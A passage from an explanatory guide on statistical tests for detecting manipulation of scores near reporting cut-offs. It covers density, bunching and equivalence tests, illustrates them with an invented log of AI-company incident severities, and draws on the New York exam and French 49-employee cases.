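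The auditor can get more records by counting events within one company, such as incidents or evaluation runs. This works only when the cut-off applies to each event. A company may have thousands of computing jobs, but the 10^25 limit applies to a model's total compute, so there is no reason for the jobs to bunch below it. A result from one company's incidents is evidence about that company, not about the industry.

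Events from one source are also not independent. One faulty software update may cause four separate incidents with nearly the same severity, and all four will tend to fall on the same side of the cut-off whether or not anyone manipulates the scores. Merging duplicate records doesn't solve this, because the four incidents are real. If records come in groups of m, and the correlation within a group is ρ, then n records carry roughly as much information as

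n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, the 40 incidents near the cut-off are worth only 16. The same split of 72.5% to 27.5% then has a probability of about 0.04 instead of 0.0032. It might still justify a closer look, but at an alarm level of 1% it would no longer count as a warning. The analysis plan's rule for grouping records should therefore cover incidents that share a cause.

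## Testing for a jump in the distribution at the cut-off

The caliper test treats each record near the cut-off as a coin toss, which works only if the window is narrow enough that the slope of the distribution hardly matters. A density test instead estimates the slope by fitting the distribution separately on each side of the cut-off, then compares the heights of the two fits at the cut-off. This lets the auditor use records from a much wider range, but the auditor has to assume more about the shape of the distribution.

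Economists developed these tests to check for manipulation that could undermine their studies. To estimate the effect of a scholarship, for example, they compare students just above the qualifying score with students just below it, a method called regression discontinuity design. The comparison can fail if students can control which side they land on. *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients learn that only one of two waiting rooms will get the real drug. Patients crowd into that room, and the test looks for similar crowding on one side of the cut-off.

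### McCrary's test

The test, which most researchers cite from the journal version of 2008, has four steps:

1. Draw a histogram with very narrow bins, none of which straddles the cut-off. Divide each count by n × b, the number of records times the bin width, to turn it into a density.
2. Fit a straight line to the bin heights on each side separately. Bins next to the cut-off get the most weight, and the weight falls steadily to zero at a distance h, the bandwidth.
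3. Read off the height at which each line meets the cut-off, and take the difference of the logarithms: θ = ln f(above) − ln f(below).
4. Divide θ by its standard error to get a t-value, which should approximately follow a standard normal distribution if there is no jump.

The standard error is

SE(θ) = √[ (1/nh) × (24/5) × (1/f(above) + 1/f(below)) ]

In the invented log of 4,000 incidents, the two bins next to the cut-off hold 29 and 11 incidents. On their own they would give densities of 0.145 and 0.055 per point of severity, but the lines also draw on calmer bins further out. Suppose that with a bandwidth of one point they meet the cut-off at 0.12 from below and 0.08 from above. Then

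θ = ln(0.08 / 0.12) = −0.405

SE(θ) = √[ (1/4000) × 4.8 × (12.5 + 8.33) ] = 0.158

and t is −2.56. Without a real jump, a t-value at least that far from zero would turn up about 1% of the time.

With 400 incidents and the same two densities, the standard error rises to 0.5 and t is −0.81, which is not statistically significant. If the true densities were 0.12 and 0.08, a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the jump about 73% of the time with 4,000 incidents and about 13% of the time with 400.

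The bandwidth affects the test much more than the bin width, which matters little as long as the bandwidth is more than about ten times as large. A wide bandwidth dilutes a surplus that sits within a few hundredths of a point of the cut-off, while a narrow one leaves few records. McCrary offers an automatic rule for choosing the bandwidth and suggests halving the result for testing, because a narrower bandwidth reduces the bias from fitting a straight line to a curve. In simulations without a jump, the test at the 5% level gave false alarms about 4 to 7% of the time, even with only 1,000 records.

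McCrary tried the method on two kinds of vote. The first data set held 16,917 contested elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1990, where neither party is likely to control the exact result of a close race. The estimated jump at the winning line was −0.060 with a standard error of 0.108, so there was no sign of sorting. The second held 35,052 roll-call votes inside the House from 1857 to 2004, where members know one another, bargain repeatedly and can see how everyone voted. The estimated jump was 0.521 with a standard error of 0.079, so the density just above 50% was about 1.7 times the density just below. Bills passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by one or two.

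McCrary argues that this jump arises because members trade votes and because the bills most likely to reach the floor are those expected to pass narrowly, so it can occur even when every vote is counted correctly. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) makes the general point that rejecting continuity does not identify the mechanism behind the jump. It also extends the test to rules with more than one measure. California's definition of a large frontier developer is such a rule, since a company can fall outside it by staying below the cut-off for either compute or revenue.

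McCrary chose both bandwidths by eye, using 0.02 for the elections, where the automatic rule suggested 0.13, and 0.03 for the roll calls, where it suggested 0.114. This was sensible because the automatic bandwidths smoothed away visible features of the data. In an audit, the analysis plan should set the rule for choosing the bandwidth in advance, so that no one can pick a bandwidth for the result it gives. The plan should also require the result at the automatic bandwidth.

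### Fitting without bins

The main alternative to McCrary's test removes some of these choices by avoiding the histogram. *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) uses the cumulative distribution, which is the share of records at or below each value. This share rises quickly where records are dense, so its slope is the density. The test fits a curve to the cumulative distribution on each side of the cut-off and compares the two slopes there.

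The software chooses the bandwidth that minimises the estimated mean squared error of the density estimates. This bandwidth is usually too wide for testing because it leaves some bias. The software estimates the bias with a polynomial one degree higher, subtracts it, and adjusts the standard error for the uncertainty this adds.

The free R package is called rddensity. For the invented log, the auditor loads the raw severities as a list of numbers and runs `summary(rddensity(X = severity, c = 7))`. The output includes the bandwidth, the number of records used on each side, the t-value and the p-value. According to the package manual, Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2024), in *Manipulation Testing Based on Density Discontinuity*, the defaults are a quadratic fit with a cubic bias correction. A few details can trip up an auditor:

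- The package places a record exactly on the cut-off in the upper group. This suits a rule that covers severities of 7.0 or more, but the EU's compute rule covers only models above 10^25 FLOP. Reversing the sign of both the data and the cut-off solves the problem.
- The option `all = TRUE` adds a second result without the bias correction. That result is not valid with the automatic bandwidth.
- A "restricted" version assumes that the two sides share the same curve apart from the jump, and has more power if this is true. It is a doubtful assumption if staff moved only the incidents nearest to the cut-off, because that also bends the curve.
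- The package also runs binomial tests, much like the caliper test, in ten windows of growing width. The plan should name the window that counts.

The two methods can disagree on the same data. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, ran both on 45 data sets from 36 political science publications. McCrary's test found a jump at the 5% level in 38% of the data sets, and rddensity found one in 11 to 16%, depending on the settings. Nobody knows which data sets contained manipulation, so the comparison cannot show which method is better. But because the choice of test can change the result so much, it matters whether the test was named in advance.

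### Scores with few distinct values

Both tests treat the measure as continuous, but severities reported to one decimal have only ten distinct values within a point of the cut-off on each side. By default, rddensity widens the bandwidth until it covers at least 23 distinct values per side. With one-decimal scores, the bandwidth would have to run from 4.7 to 9.2, and incidents that far from 7.0 provide little evidence about what happened there. With the raw two-decimal severities, 23 values take up less than a quarter of a point, which is one more reason to ask for values before rounding.

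Sometimes no finer values exist, as when staff grade incidents in whole numbers from 1 to 10. Brigham Frandsen proposed a test for such data in 2017, in a study of union elections. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) describes Frandsen's test as a version of McCrary's idea that counts the units on each side of the cut-off. The 2026 paper's own proposal relies on Benford's law, which is a poor fit for such a severity scale.

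When a metric has very few levels, no method can reveal much from the counts alone. If a company scores 300 incidents as 6 and 150 as 7, the scores may be bunched below 7, or more severe incidents may just be less common. The counts at 5 and 8 are only weak evidence for either explanation. An auditor would learn more by rescoring some of the incidents.

### What the tests have to assume

Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, proved that a large class of tests for bunching cannot work without further assumptions. They define bunching more narrowly than an auditor would, as a positive probability of landing on exactly one value in an otherwise smooth distribution. They showed that if the alternative is any smooth distribution, every test in this class has power no greater than its false-alarm rate. A test that raises a false alarm up to 5% of the time would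 therefore detect real bunching at most 5% of the time.

The proof relies on the fact that a smooth distribution can closely approximate a spike. Suppose 2% of incidents have a severity of exactly 6.90. A smooth distribution can place the same 2% between 6.8999 and 6.9001, or in an interval a thousand times narrower. No sample allows a test to distinguish all of these smooth distributions from the spike, at least if tiny changes in the data don't flip the test's verdict. Most tests used in practice are stable in this way.

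One way around this is to look for records at exactly 6.90. A continuous measure would hit that value with probability zero, so one such record is enough to reject continuity. If a share δ of records sits there, the test has power 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ for n records, or about 98% for δ = 0.01 and n = 400. The test is useless for a log with rounded values, where honestly reported incidents also land on exactly 6.90.

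As a practical remedy, the auditor can assume a limit on how steeply the honest distribution rises or falls. Such limits are often reasonable. For example, nothing about incidents themselves would make those of severity 6.98 three times as common as those of severity 7.02. But the limit comes from knowledge of the subject, and the auditor should state it in the plan. Bertanha and Moreira also simulated the related problem of testing for a jump in an average outcome. When the true curve was continuous but steep at the cut-off, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of up to 24%.

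The tests differ in how smooth the density must be. Firmin (2026), in *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings*, notes that McCrary's test requires the density to have three continuous derivatives on each side of the cut-off, while the method of Cattaneo and colleagues requires one, so both can give wrong results near spikes and kinks. Bugni and Canay's test counts how many of the records nearest the cut-off fall on each side. It requires only that the density have a limit as it approaches the cut-off from each side.

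Firmin's own test makes the same weak assumption but uses distances. The auditor takes, say, the 30 nearest records on each side, measures the distance from the cut-off to the farthest record in each group, and divides the distance below by the sum of the two. Without a jump, the result should be near one half. If records are twice as dense below the cut-off, the distance below is only half the distance above, and the result should be near one third. In the theoretical limit of large samples, this test has on average 5.6 percentage points more power than Bugni and Canay's when one side is twice as dense as the other. The number of records taken on each side still matters. In one deliberately difficult simulation without a jump, Firmin's rule of thumb for choosing that number led to false alarms 62% of the time.

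### Manipulation that leaves no jump

Even an ideal density test detects only manipulation that changes the density at the cut-off. McCrary gives the example of teachers who grade an exam that decides which pupils attend summer school. The teachers fail some pupils who just passed but would benefit from the classes, and pass an equal number who just failed but would not benefit. The number of pupils on each side of the cut-off stays the same, so the test does not detect the manipulation even though many scores are false.

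Something similar could happen inside an AI company. A product team might mark incidents down to avoid reporting them, while a security team marks others up to get more staff. If nine incidents move each way across 7.0, the number on each side stays the same, so the counts don't reveal the manipulation. The edit history would still show eighteen changes, so the auditor should check it as well as the final values.

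McCrary suggested that the test is informative when everyone who adjusts a value moves it in the same direction. Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, showed that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a smooth density to establish that a regression discontinuity study is valid. Their replacement condition covers only precise manipulation, all of which must favour the same side of the cut-off. Manipulation can be precise in two ways. A teacher who raises a score to exactly the pass mark controls the result precisely. A pupil who retakes an exam only after failing doesn't control the result but decides precisely when to try again, which also distorts the distribution of scores around the pass mark. A company does the same if it repeats a dangerous-capability test only after an unfavourable score.

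Their condition is enough for researchers who estimate the effects of programmes, but not for regulators. If a company scores every incident 0.3 points too low, all the manipulation goes in one direction and the distribution stays smooth. An incident that deserved 7.2 is scored 6.9 and goes unreported. The density test cannot detect this, however many records the auditor has.

### When the test finds nothing

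A non-significant result may mean that there is no jump or that there are too few records to detect one, though people often mistake it for proof that there is no jump. Fitzgerald points out that this gives anyone who hopes to find nothing an incentive to throw data away, because a non-significant result is more likely with fewer records. A company's own consultant could get a reassuring t-value by testing one quarter's incidents instead of three years' worth.

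An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. Before seeing the data, the auditor sets the largest jump that would be too small to matter, as a density ratio ε. The starting assumption is that the jump is larger than this, and the data have to rule that out. Using McCrary's estimate, Fitzgerald's version computes the interval

θ ± 1.645 × SE(θ)

and concludes that the jump is negligible only if the whole interval lies between −ln ε and ln ε. The multiplier 1.645 corresponds to an error rate of 5%. For ε = 1.5, which allows a density up to 50% higher or a third lower above the cut-off than below it, the limits are ±0.405.

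| Data | t-value | Interval for the density ratio, above to below | Within 0.67 to 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House elections | −0.56 | 0.79 to 1.12 | Yes |
| House roll calls | 6.6 | 1.48 to 1.92 | No |
| Invented log, 4,000 incidents | −2.56 | 0.51 to 0.86 | No |
| Invented log, 400 incidents | −0.81 | 0.29 to 1.52 | No |

The elections and the smaller log both have unremarkable t-values, but only the elections pass. The smaller log's 400 incidents are compatible both with no jump and with a 71% fall in density at the cut-off, so the auditor can't tell whether there is a jump in that log.

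Published research often fails this standard. In 44% of Fitzgerald's 45 data sets, McCrary's estimate could not rule out a jump of 50%. Getting the failure rate below 5% would require treating a jump of 350% as negligible. Ignoring direction, the average jump was equivalent to a rise of 26%. Most of the data sets were vote shares, where large-scale manipulation would be surprising, so some of these failures probably occurred because there were too few records near the cut-off.

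The number of records the auditor needs depends largely on ε. If the density is about 0.1 on both sides, the bandwidth is one point and the estimated jump is zero, ruling out a 50% jump takes about 1,600 records and ruling out a 10% jump takes about 29,000. Fitzgerald recommends asking independent experts to set ε for each study. In an audit, the regulator is the obvious choice, since a company would prefer a large ε. Fitzgerald's lddtest command, available for R and Stata, does the calculation.

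### Lessons from p-hacking

The largest trial of density tests has been on scientific publications. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one with the most favourable p-value, usually one below 0.05. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2019), in *Detecting p-hacking*, showed that without p-hacking, the density of p-values from most common statistical tests should be continuous and never rise as p-values get larger, whatever the true effects are. They also derived upper limits on the density for t-tests.

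They then applied six tests to 49,838 results from 640 papers in three leading economics journals. Four gave a warning at the 10% level, but the density test did not. The warnings came mainly from rounding. Authors had reported estimates and standard errors to only a few digits, and 427 results had a t-value of exactly 2, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.046. When Elliott and colleagues used data with random digits added to undo the rounding, all four warnings disappeared. With one result drawn at random from each paper, only the test that used the new upper limits gave a warning.

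Rounding was a bigger problem in a larger collection of p-values from biomedical and other journals. The density test found a jump at 0.05 in four of six disciplines before the correction for rounding and in one after it. Elliott and colleagues consider the test poorly suited to those data because some of the jumps created by rounding remain after the correction. An auditor of AI evaluation scores faces the same problem if the scores come from published reports instead of raw logs.

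Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, found that the tests' power can be quite low and depends heavily on how researchers p-hack. As with repeated evaluation runs, stopping at the first result below 0.05 creates a jump that density tests can detect. Always reporting the smallest of several p-values creates no such jump, and only tests based on the upper limits have any power to detect that practice.

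A later comparison, *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025), was more discouraging. It simulated both practices with data from real medical trials and tried eight tests. Seven of them, including all six from Elliott and colleagues' earlier work, had no meaningful ability to detect either practice. Taking the most suspicious result from the seven did not help either. The eighth, a new "projection test", detected both practices while controlling the rate of false alarms. However, the comparison left out three newer tests that had done well in other simulations.

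A jump at a p-value of 0.05 can appear even when every researcher is honest, because journals prefer significant results and may reject papers with a p-value of 0.06. The tests cannot distinguish this selection by journals from manipulation by researchers without further assumptions. Regulators have the same problem when they see only the reports that companies choose to file. But an auditor with the full log can repeat the test with the excluded runs and incidents included.

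## Estimating how many records were moved

A density test can show that incidents suddenly become rarer at 7.0, but the regulator will also want to know roughly how many reports it should have received and didn't. Tax economists estimate this kind of number with the bunching estimator. They set aside the records near the cut-off, fit a smooth curve to the rest, and extend the curve across the gap. The extended curve estimates the counterfactual distribution, meaning the counts they would have seen if no records had been moved. The difference between the curve and the actual counts is used to estimate how many records were moved.

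*Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) presented the first published estimator of this kind, which in effect draws a straight line across the gap. *Adjustment Costs and Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty and colleagues, 2011) replaced the line with a polynomial, a curve built from powers of the variable. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) then adapted the method to the type of cut-off that most reporting rules use.

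### Kinks and notches

Economists distinguish kinks, where the cost of each further unit changes, from notches, where the total cost jumps. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) describes a kink as a break in the slope of people's choice set and a notch as a break in its level.

The threshold for Denmark's top income tax is a kink. In 2000, Danes paid about 63% on each krone they earned above DKr 267,600, but the tax on the kroner below that line stayed the same, so going 100 kroner over added only about 63 kroner in tax. Pakistan's income tax had notches, because each bracket's rate applied to the whole income. When a self-employed person's income passed 300,000 rupees, the rate on all of it rose by 2.5 percentage points. One extra rupee therefore added about 7,500 rupees in tax, and anyone slightly over the line could have kept more money by earning less.

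Most reporting rules are notches too. An incident scored 7.0 needs a full report, while one scored 6.9 needs none. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP takes on all the systemic-risk duties at once. In a kink, the duty would grow with the excess, such as a fee for every further 10^24 FLOP, and none of the compute cut-offs in the EU or the three American states works like that.

A notch should produce a surplus of records on the favourable side of the line and a shortage on the other. The shortage should be largest near the line and shrink with distance, because lowering a 7.1 to 6.9 takes less effort than lowering a 7.6 to 6.9 and avoids the same duty. Some records usually remain even near the line. In the range where Pakistanis would have been better off earning less, about 90% of wage earners and 50 to 80% of the self-employed stayed in that range. Kleven and Waseem attribute much of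 this to people not knowing or not noticing the rules. An auditor who finds many incidents at 7.1 therefore can't conclude that none were lowered.

### The calculation

An auditor would go through five steps:

1. Sort the incidents into narrow bins, with one edge exactly at the cut-off, and count them.
2. Choose the band to leave out. It has to include both the places the moved records came from and the places they went.
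3. Fit a polynomial to the counts outside the band.
4. Use it to predict the count in each bin inside the band.
5. Add up the differences separately below and above the cut-off.

A single regression does the third and fourth steps:

cⱼ = β₀ + β₁sⱼ + β₂sⱼ² + … + βₚsⱼᵖ + Σₖ γₖ · 1[j = k] + εⱼ

Here cⱼ is the number of records in bin j, sⱼ is the severity at its midpoint, p is the degree of the polynomial and εⱼ is the error. The sum runs over the bins k in the band. Each of those bins gets its own γ, which fits its count perfectly and so stops it from influencing the curve. The prediction ĉⱼ uses only the β terms. With the favourable side below the cut-off, the excess mass B and the missing mass M are

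B = Σ (cⱼ − ĉⱼ), over the bins in the band below the cut-off

M = Σ (ĉⱼ − cⱼ), over the bins in the band at or above it

Moving an incident from 7.1 to 6.9 adds one record to the surplus below the cut-off (B) and one to the shortage above it (M), so B and M should be equal. Researchers also use this rule to choose the band. It is usually easy to see where the surplus below a notch begins, but the shortage above fades out gradually. In *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, Waseem therefore starts with the upper edge just above the cut-off, where M is much too small, and raises it in small steps, refitting the curve each time, until M equals B. A kink leaves no visible shortage to measure, so Chetty and colleagues raised the part of the curve above the Danish cut-off until the area under the whole curve matched the actual number of taxpayers.

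The rule can fail in an audit if staff delete a severe incident or never log it. The incident is then missing above the cut-off and doesn't reappear below, so M is larger than B. An auditor who raised the upper edge only until the two matched would stop too early and miss the difference. It is safer to fix the band in the analysis plan and keep the balance between M and B as a check.

Round numbers need a separate correction. Almost 60% of self-employed Pakistanis reported incomes in whole thousands of rupees, and the tax cut-offs were also round numbers. Kleven and Waseem added terms to the regression for different kinds of round number, such as multiples of 5,000 and of 50,000. They used the heaps at round numbers with no tax change to estimate how large a heap to expect at a cut-off, and counted only the excess as a response to tax. When a 2008 reform removed the notches for wage earners,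 the bunching and missing mass at those cut-offs disappeared.

### Thirty incidents in the invented log

In the invented log, suppose the fitted curve is flat near the cut-off and predicts 20 incidents for every 0.05 of severity. The auditor leaves out the band from 6.80 to 7.29.

| Raw severity | Incidents | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.80–6.84 | 39 | 20 | +19 |
| 6.85–6.94 | 42 | 40 | +2 |
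| 6.95–6.99 | 29 | 20 | +9 |
| 7.00–7.04 | 11 | 20 | −9 |
| 7.05–7.14 | 38 | 40 | −2 |
| 7.15–7.29 | 41 | 60 | −19 |

The curve predicts 80 incidents in the part of the band below the cut-off, but there are 110, so the excess B is 30. It predicts 120 in the part above, but there are 90, so the shortfall M is also 30. About 30 incidents were therefore moved below the cut-off, a quarter of the 120 predicted in the upper part.

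Only nine of the moved incidents fell within the caliper test's narrow window. Most of the others form a second cluster at 6.80–6.84, with a matching shortage from 7.15 upwards, whereas the effect of a notch should fade steadily with distance from the cut-off. Perhaps changing one entry in the severity formula lowers the score by about 0.4, so that an incident at 7.2 drops to 6.8. An auditor who left out only the scores from 6.90 to 7.09 when fitting the curve would have missed these incidents, and they would have distorted the fit.

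The estimate gives the number of incidents that moved but doesn't identify them. If nothing else is known about an incident in the lower part of the band, the chance that it moved is 30 in 110, or 27%. "Moved" also doesn't mean "falsified", since staff may have made some incidents less severe by acting quickly.

Researchers usually calculate the standard error with a bootstrap. They draw at random, with replacement, from the errors left over from the regression and add the draws to the fitted counts to produce an artificial histogram. They then repeat the estimate on, say, 200 such histograms and take the standard deviation of the results. Chetty and colleagues had tax records for the entire Danish population, so their standard error measures how well the polynomial fits rather than sampling error. At the top-tax cut-off they found a surplus equal to 81% of the normal height of a 1,000-kroner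 bin, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

Simple arithmetic gives a rough figure for the invented log. If incidents are independent, the variance of a count is about equal to its expected value, which is 80 for the lower part and 120 for the upper. The average of B and M then has a standard error of

½ × √(80 + 120) ≈ 7

even if the curve is exactly right. The 95% range is about 16 to 44 moved incidents.

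The real uncertainty is larger when the same source keeps producing similar values. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found that standard methods overestimated bunching among charities. They also falsely detected bunching too often in simulations with household incomes, which depend on the previous year's income. User counts that a platform publishes every six months have the same problem.

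### The New York Regents exams

School exams are more like incident scores than taxes are, because people assign the marks by judgement. High school students in New York have to pass Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate, and for many years teachers at the student's own school marked the exams. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the important pass marks were 55 and 65. Here, it was better to score above the cut-off than below it.

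*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examines 1.6 million core exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. Too few scores fell just below the pass marks, and too many fell at or just above them.

The researchers used the marking rules to choose the band in advance. Teachers had to mark maths and science exams a second time if the score was between 60 and 64, so the band around 65 began at 60. It ended at the highest score that a failing student could reach with one more point on an open question. In maths and science, this was usually the pass mark. In English, one extra essay point typically added four points to the final score and could turn a 63 into a 67, so the band extended further.

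With a sixth-degree polynomial, the missing and excess masses were similar in size without any adjustment, and Dee and colleagues averaged the two. They estimated that teachers had manipulated 5.7% of all core exams and 43.9% of those in the bands around the pass marks. Across schools, the share within those bands ranged from 24% at the 10th percentile to 56% at the 90th.

Honest second marking doesn't explain this, because it would have lowered some scores as well as raising others. That should have left a surplus just below 50, and there was none. State-marked tests for younger pupils in the city also had important cut-offs, and the distribution of their scores was smooth around those cut-offs.

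Formal incentives don't seem to explain the manipulation either. Teachers manipulated 60% of the exams in the band before New York began to judge schools by these results and 42% afterwards. In a trial of bonuses for school staff, they manipulated 41% in schools that could earn the bonus and 44% in the others. Dee and colleagues think that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. A company's incident scores could likewise bunch even if its managers never asked for lower ones.

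Newspapers exposed the pattern in February 2011, and in May the state told schools to stop rescoring exams just below the pass marks. In 2012, some schools joined a pilot scheme in which teachers from other schools marked the exams at central locations. The estimated share of manipulated exams in the band around 65 fell at each step:

| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
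| 2010, before the reforms | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, after the ban on rescoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, with central marking only in pilot schools | 0.4% | 12.3% |

By June 2013 all the city's high schools used central marking, and the manipulation seems to have stopped completely. No school combined central marking with rescoring, so we don't know whether central marking would have been enough on its own.

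The reforms also allowed the researchers to estimate the effects of the extra marks. A student whose score teachers had raised above the pass mark was about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to meet the requirements for a more advanced diploma.

The pilot schools provide a check on the estimator. Once their teachers no longer did the marking, the same calculation gave an estimate close to zero, so the excess at 65 measured earlier with the polynomial was probably due to manipulation rather than a natural hump in the scores.

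### The assumed shape of the missing piece

Few audits have a check that good. Without one, the answer depends on what shape the auditor assumes for the distribution inside the band, such as a straight line or a polynomial. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, argue that the data contain no information about this shape, because people's responses to the cut-off have changed the counts there.

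Blomquist and colleagues studied the elasticity of taxable income, which measures how strongly reported income responds when people keep a larger share of each extra dollar. A spike at a kink might mean that people respond strongly to tax, or that many would have earned about that much anyway. They proved that, for any positive elasticity, some smooth distribution of preferences would produce exactly the observed incomes. The amount of bunching at a notch doesn't determine the elasticity either.

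Defenders of the method reply that any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Blomquist and colleagues answer that this is circular, because the length of the stretch depends on how strongly people respond, which is what the method is meant to estimate. An auditor is in a somewhat better position if the scoring rules limit how far one change can move a score, as they did in New York.

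The choice of band and curve can greatly change the estimate. Blomquist and colleagues studied 1960s tax returns of American married couples around the income where the marginal tax rate rose from 0 to 16%. As they widened the band from $1,000 to $4,000 on each side, the estimated elasticity rose from 0.09 to 0.39 with Saez's straight line and from 0.16 to 0.45 with a polynomial.

The invented log has the same weakness. Honestly reported severities could have a small hump below 7.0 and a dip above it, with 22, 24, 25 and 23 incidents in the four bins below the cut-off and 20, 18, 16, 16, 17 and 19 in the six above. They could also have a dip first and then a hump, with 19, 17, 16 and 18 below and 20, 22, 24, 23, 21 and 20 above. Both shapes connect smoothly to the 20 incidents per bin outside the band.

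| Assumed honest shape | Expected below 7.0 | Expected above | Moved | Share of those due above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80 | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| Hump, then dip | 94 | 106 | 16 | 15% |
| Dip, then hump | 70 | 130 | 40 | 31% |

B equals M in all three cases, so the balancing rule doesn't distinguish between them. Neither does the bootstrap, because every artificial histogram starts from the same assumed curve.

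### Reporting a range

The best reply to the objection is to state a weaker assumption and report every answer it allows. Blomquist and colleagues do this by limiting how far the density inside the band can rise above or fall below its values at the edges. In their tax example, assuming that the density stays between the two edge values gave an elasticity of 0.04 to 0.14 for the narrowest band. For the widest band, even this fairly strict assumption gave a range of 0 to 1.5, which is too wide to be of much use.

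If honest reporting would have put 18 to 22 incidents in every bin in the invented log's band (within 10% of 20), and the total of 200 is right, the four bins below the cut-off would have held 72 to 88 incidents, so between 22 and 38 were moved. With a margin of 25%, the range is 10 to 50. If no incidents were moved, the honest distribution must average 27.5 incidents per bin just below 7.0 and 15 just above, with about 20 per bin on either side of the band. This is possible, but someone at the company should be able to explain why incidents would follow that pattern.

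Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, provide a free Stata package, bunching, that shows how the estimate changes with the assumption. They applied their methods to an American tax credit for people with low earnings. The results were robust to different assumptions for unmarried self-employed taxpayers but not for married ones.

In *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, Goff proposes a condition that an auditor can partly test. The logarithm of the share of records below each value, and the logarithm of the share above it, must both follow curves that never bend upwards. This limits how abruptly the density can change without fixing its exact shape. To test the condition, the auditor uses a reference distribution from a time or place without the cut-off. If the condition holds there, and the reference distribution closely matches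 the audited one where both are visible, the auditor can reasonably assume that the condition also holds inside the band.

Goff checked 27 published bunching studies, two-thirds of which included such a reference distribution. The condition seemed to hold by eye in nearly all cases, but formal tests found violations in a substantial minority. Most were small, and they occurred mainly when the measure was not monetary. Severity scores are not monetary either, so an auditor should test the condition before relying on it. Incidents from a product outside the reporting duty would be a good reference if the same staff score them on the same scale. If the distribution of those scores is flat between 6.8 and 7.3, a natural hump is a much less convincing explanation for the 30 incidents.

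## Telling false reports from real changes and innocent causes

Suppose the auditor is fairly sure that about 30 incidents in the invented log ended up below 7.0 when they would otherwise have scored higher. The cause could be false reporting, real avoidance or measurement discretion. The pattern could also come from how someone put the data together, without anybody having responded to the cut-off.

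These explanations can produce the same histogram, so the auditor usually needs other evidence to tell them apart. Researchers using French company statistics, for example, could compare two counts of the same employees.

### French firms with 49 employees

Many French rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. Among other things, these companies must set up a works council to represent their staff, share profits with employees and have an auditor certify their accounts. Far more companies declare 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns.

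*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, 2016) treated this as companies really staying small to escape the rules, and used the distribution of company sizes to estimate what the rules cost the economy. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) gives that estimate as 3.4% of GDP, or €92 billion in 2019, and argues that it rests on a doubtful assumption.

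Askenazy and colleagues recounted the employees from payroll records. Employers have to file the start and end dates and the hours worked for every job, and they risk heavy fines for errors. There was an obvious spike at 49 employees in the 2006 tax returns, but none in the payroll records for the same year.

Two sources can differ simply because they count different things. The tax return used the average number of people employed at the end of each quarter, whereas the official payroll figure was in full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees counted as one. The researchers therefore recalculated the tax return's measure from the payroll records, and that distribution had no spike either.

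They then compared each company's declared count with its payroll count. At every size, only 10 to 20% of companies declared the exact payroll count, so inaccurate counts were normal. But the share that declared too few employees rose sharply, from about 50% to about 70%, around a payroll count of 50. Carelessness alone wouldn't explain a change at that number.

The size of the errors is even more revealing. Unusually many companies with 50 employees on the payroll declared one too few, unusually many with 51 declared two too few, and so on. Each time, the extra errors brought the declared number to 49. The pattern was still detectable among companies with more than 70 employees.

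Random errors in the payroll records are a poor explanation for the gap between the payroll and declared counts. If many companies really stopped at 49, and the payroll count was often wrong by one or two in either direction, the errors would flatten the spike in the payroll data. They would also make some companies that truthfully declared 49 look as if they had 51 employees and had declared two too few, and others look as if they had 47 and had declared two too many. Askenazy and colleagues found no such pattern among the companies that declared too many.

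Companies lose little by reporting a false headcount in the tax return, because the headcount doesn't affect their tax and an error brings no tax penalty. The works council and profit-sharing rules legally depended on full-time equivalents over a long period, but outsiders can't look that figure up, so a trade union searching for companies without a works council sees only the declared headcount.

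Whether a company followed the rules seems to have depended on the headcount it declared. The share of companies with a works council the following year jumped from about 25% to 60% where the declared headcount passed 49. There was almost no jump where the recalculated full-time equivalent reached 50, although that figure was much closer to the legal test.

This matters a lot to the economic argument, because if a company declares 49 employees, has 53 and never sets up a works council, the rules haven't stopped it from hiring anyone. Askenazy and colleagues also found that companies that under-declared went on to grow about as much as similar companies that didn't. They can't rule out that a few companies really stayed at 49, but if enough companies had done so to cause the spike, it should have been visible in the payroll records.

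Some of the rule-breaking may still have been innocent. Companies that declared exactly 50 employees had works councils less often than those that declared 51, and further analysis suggested that some managers or employees wrongly believed the duties began at 51.

### Other rules at the same number

French companies also lose several benefits when they reach 50 employees. In some rural areas, for example, companies with fewer than 50 employees pay no social security contributions on new hires for a year. Askenazy and colleagues found a slight rise in the weight of these contributions at 50 declared employees, so some companies may have under-declared to keep a benefit. The histogram can't separate that motive from a wish to avoid a works council.

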